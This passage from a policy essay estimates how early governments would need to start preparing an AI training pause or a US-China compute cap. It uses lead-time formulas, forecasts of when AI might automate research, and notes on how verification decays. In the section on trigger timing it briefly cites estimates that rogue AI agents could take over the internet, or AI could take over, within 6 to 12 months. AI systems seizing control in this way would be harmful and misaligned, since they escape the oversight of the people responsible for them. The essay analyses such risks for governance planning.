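Several of the disputes above are factual in this sense. Researchers could find out whether dangerous abilities show up in tests before they cause harm, how fast training is becoming more efficient, and whether inspectors can catch a country that cheats. But the evidence may come too late to be useful, and people who disagree about the risk may also disagree about what counts as evidence.

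Bostrom's argument depends on a value judgment that no test can settle. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and when discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he said he would not claim this is the right view overall. In 2003 he showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if future generations also count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

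People who agree on the odds can still disagree about how much surveillance to accept for a given amount of safety, how bad it would be if China built superintelligence first, and whether it is worse to stop a harmless model or to let a dangerous one through. Legislators have to take a position on the last question when they write a trigger, because they must decide what happens when test results are unclear.

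## When would preparation have to begin?

Preparation has to be finished by the time the trigger comes. With plausible but rough numbers, the United States would have to start preparing a unilateral pause two to nine months before the trigger, and a compute cap agreed with China one and a half to eight years before it. Readers can repeat the short calculation behind both ranges with their own figures.

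### The calculation

Preparation proceeds along two lines at once. On the first, supporters build a coalition, which takes C months, and the coalition then secures the legal authority, which takes L more. On the second, engineers and inspectors get verification ready in V months. A government needs both, so the slower line sets the preparation time:

P = the larger of (C + L) and V

Lead time = P + A

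Latest start = expected trigger date − P

The last formula leaves out activation time (A) because activation begins only when the trigger occurs. Activation must then fit into the remaining warning time.

The next table applies this to two measures. All inputs are in months and are illustrative, based only loosely on earlier cases and published estimates.

| | US pause, low | US pause, high | US-China cap, low | US-China cap, high |
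|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition (C) | 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Law or treaty (L) | 1 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Coalition and law together | 2 | 9 | 18 | 72 |
| Verification (V) | 1 | 6 | 12 | 96 |
| **Preparation time (P)** | **2** | **9** | **18** | **96** |
| Activation (A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Lead time** | **2** | **10** | **19** | **99** |

The US pause relies on existing powers. In the low case the president is nearly convinced already, government lawyers adapt a power they have used before, and whistleblowers do most of the checking. In the high case it takes six months to win over the White House and three to find a legal basis that might survive in court, while officials spend six months choosing auditors and placing them inside the companies.

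If existing powers do not cover training, Congress would have to act, and even nine months would be far too short. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposals estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years from the start of the process, and therefore thought drafting a bill should come first. Another reader doubted that the law constrains a president that much. The June order against Anthropic supports the second reader on how fast the government can act, but it restricted access to finished models rather than training and lasted only 18 days.

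In the low case for the US-China cap, both governments become alarmed within six months, negotiate a short agreement in a year and rely on inspectors who count chips. In the high case, the politics take six years, and the governments insist on new chips that report their own activity, which take eight years to develop and deploy widely. Faster diplomacy would not shorten the high case, because the governments would still have to wait for the chips.

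Governments that start preparing late may still be able to act, but with more disruption. The AI Futures Project expects that without preparation, an international pause might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because nobody could check what the chips were doing. IFP similarly warns that without better verification, pacing, a milder measure, "could become a euphemism for pausing".

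### How soon might the trigger come?

The closest thing to a published warning time is Amodei's September estimate that a more capable group of rogue AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He was describing one kind of incident, and what could happen rather than what probably will. Counted from his essay, that period ends between March and September 2027, which left three to nine months as of early December. If work began at once, a US pause would fit into that time at the low estimate of how long it would take. At the high estimate, neither the pause nor any version of the cap would fit.

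Most other forecasts give dates for a milestone that could serve as a trigger, usually when AI can do AI research by itself. These forecasts moved sharply in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

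The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier,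 even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

Others are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher that year at somewhat below half, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The futurist Ramez Naam was skeptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026. In August, IFP cited a simple METR forecast that AI would do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032,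 and noted that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had shown no recent acceleration.

The table shows the latest start for three trigger dates that cover much of this range.

| Trigger date | US pause, low | US pause, high | US-China cap, low | US-China cap, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | May 2027 | October 2026 | January 2026 | July 2019 |
| January 2029 | November 2028 | April 2028 | July 2027 | January 2021 |
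| January 2032 | November 2031 | April 2031 | July 2030 | January 2024 |

If the trigger comes in July 2027, only the fastest version of the US pause can still start in time. A cap that depends on new chips is too late for all three dates, because work started in December 2026 would finish in December 2034. But some of the work is already under way, so anyone repeating the calculation should count only the months that remain.

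A planner who uses the most likely date will also be late about half the time. It is safer to choose a date with only a 10 percent chance that the trigger comes first, since being ready a year early means a year of extra upkeep, while being a year late may make the restriction useless. In the AI Futures Project's revision, the most bullish forecaster moved the expected date about a year earlier in under three months. That one-year shift is longer than the whole preparation time for a US pause.

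People may also fail to notice that a trigger has been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. It published this on November 5, almost four months later, after unusually close access to the company. A government with less access could lose more warning time.

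### Why everything is rarely ready at once

Suppose that within a year, a law has a 50 percent chance of being ready, an agency to enforce it 60 percent, and verification 30 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9 percent.

The chance is higher if they tend to succeed together, but it can't exceed 30 percent, because verification is missing in the other 70 percent of cases. It could be below 9 percent if the three compete for the same few experts.

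A shock makes the law, the agency and verification more likely to succeed together, because legislators who are alarmed enough to pass a law are also more willing to fund the agency, and alarmed companies are more willing to let inspectors in. But a shock helps the technical work of verification least. Suppose a disaster raises the chance of success to 90 percent for the law, 80 percent for the agency and only 40 percent for verification. The chance that all three succeed is then about 29 percent if they are independent and at most 40 percent if they are not.

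Spending more on engineers cannot speed up all of the preparation, because some steps have to follow one another. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists secure add-on processors, jointly trusted data centers, and chips that can run AI models but not train them among the work that needs an early start. The chips would take at least two years to develop and test before factories could mass-produce them.

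*The Scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay from September 2026, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about what to do first. It expects a president who became seriously worried about superintelligence to act as Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis, with about fifteen advisers and thirteen days, rather than as diplomats did with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. In its scenario, two to four weeks of frantic work produce an interim deal with China that gains about three months. Both sides rely on spies, satellites and inspectors because their officials already trust these and would have no time to learn to trust anything else.

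According to the essay, fewer than 100 people now work seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, but a hundred or a thousand times as many could do so after such a crisis. Work on advanced hardware can therefore wait, and the people working on this today should prepare inspection procedures, chip accounts and a memo for the emergency meeting.

The essay is persuasive about the first weeks, since no government will rely on an unfamiliar device for its security in the middle of a crisis. It is less persuasive about the months after that, because if the quickest secure processor takes a year, the two governments would have to renew a three-month deal three times before they had one, and either side could leave at each renewal. A small early effort on the slowest hardware could reduce the number of renewals needed, even if most of the money arrives later.

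In the example, extra effort before any shock also adds most when it goes to verification. Raising verification's chance from 30 to 70 percent lifts the combined chance from 9 to 21 percent. Raising the law's chance by the same 40 points lifts the combined chance only to 16 percent, and even a law that was certain to pass would lift it only to 18 percent.

### How preparation decays

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it could not be ready for a 2027 trigger, or if it has no fallback when the crucial events come later. The second requirement is easy to neglect, because finished preparations become less useful over time.

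Stockpiles are the clearest example. In 2006 California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks for a pandemic. In 2011 the state was short of money and stopped paying for their upkeep, which saved at most $5.8 million a year, less than 3 percent of what the equipment had cost. It no longer had the mobile hospitals when COVID-19 arrived. More than 2,000 ventilators in the federal stockpile were also unavailable in 2020 because a maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer.

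Preparations for an AI restriction would probably become outdated or unusable faster than ventilators do. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, which is the low end of current estimates, a compute cap left unchanged for two years would allow models that needed nine times as much compute when the cap was set.

Some monitoring tools would also need constant renewal. In one method, inspectors briefly read a developer's code while recording the power use and network traffic of permitted work, and later check that the chips still show the same pattern. They need to see code again whenever the developer introduces a new type of work. If inspections lapsed for a year, many of the recorded patterns could be useless.

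Staff also leave. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have 184 employees. If 15 percent left each year, about 82 of the original 184 would remain after five years. Replacements can learn the procedures, but few would have practiced them unless the agency held regular exercises.

Large exercises are expensive. TOPOFF 2, a five-day US rehearsal of terrorist attacks in 2003, cost about $16 million, though that is much less than the $84 million a year that IFP recommends for the center. IFP also proposes a competition that would double as an exercise. Teams would run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. A suitable cluster for developing the tools might cost tens of millions of dollars, and several teams could share it.

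### What is worth doing even if no trigger comes

The strongest candidates for early work would pay for themselves in a world where AI never becomes dangerous enough to restrict. IFP chose its 23 recommendations partly on this basis. Each should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, cost little or bring clear benefits if the risks prove small, avoid penalizing careful companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse. Several tasks seem to pass:

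| Task | Use for a restriction | Use if no trigger comes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff a government testing agency | Judges whether the condition is met | Advises on cyberattacks, biology and export controls |
| Require incident reports and protect whistleblowers | Gives earlier warning | Exposes ordinary safety failures |
| Keep track of advanced chips | Shows inspectors where to look | Helps catch smugglers |
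| Protect model weights from theft | Keeps a halted model from spreading | Protects companies from spies |
| Strengthen defenses against cyberattacks and disease | Raises the level of danger at which a halt is needed | Reduces harm from hackers and natural outbreaks |
| Draft a bill and an emergency plan | Saves months on the legal line | Little, but costs little |

Securing model weights is most urgent, because protecting them against the most capable states could take many years and nobody can recover a copy once it has spread. Defenses also take time to build, and IFP estimated in August that Chinese organizations could widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, whatever American regulators did.

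The case for a trial of the AI Futures Project's minimum share for safety research is less clear. The research could be useful even if the restrictions were never triggered, and the trial would show which rules need fixing. But the companies would give up some revenue or progress, so people who think the risk is very small would reasonably object.

Chips designed only to run AI models, not train them, are harder to justify on these grounds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be impossible to stop a determined state from training on them, and that investment in AI chips could speed up dangerous development. They would be worth the money mainly to a government that already expects to need a long agreement with a rival.
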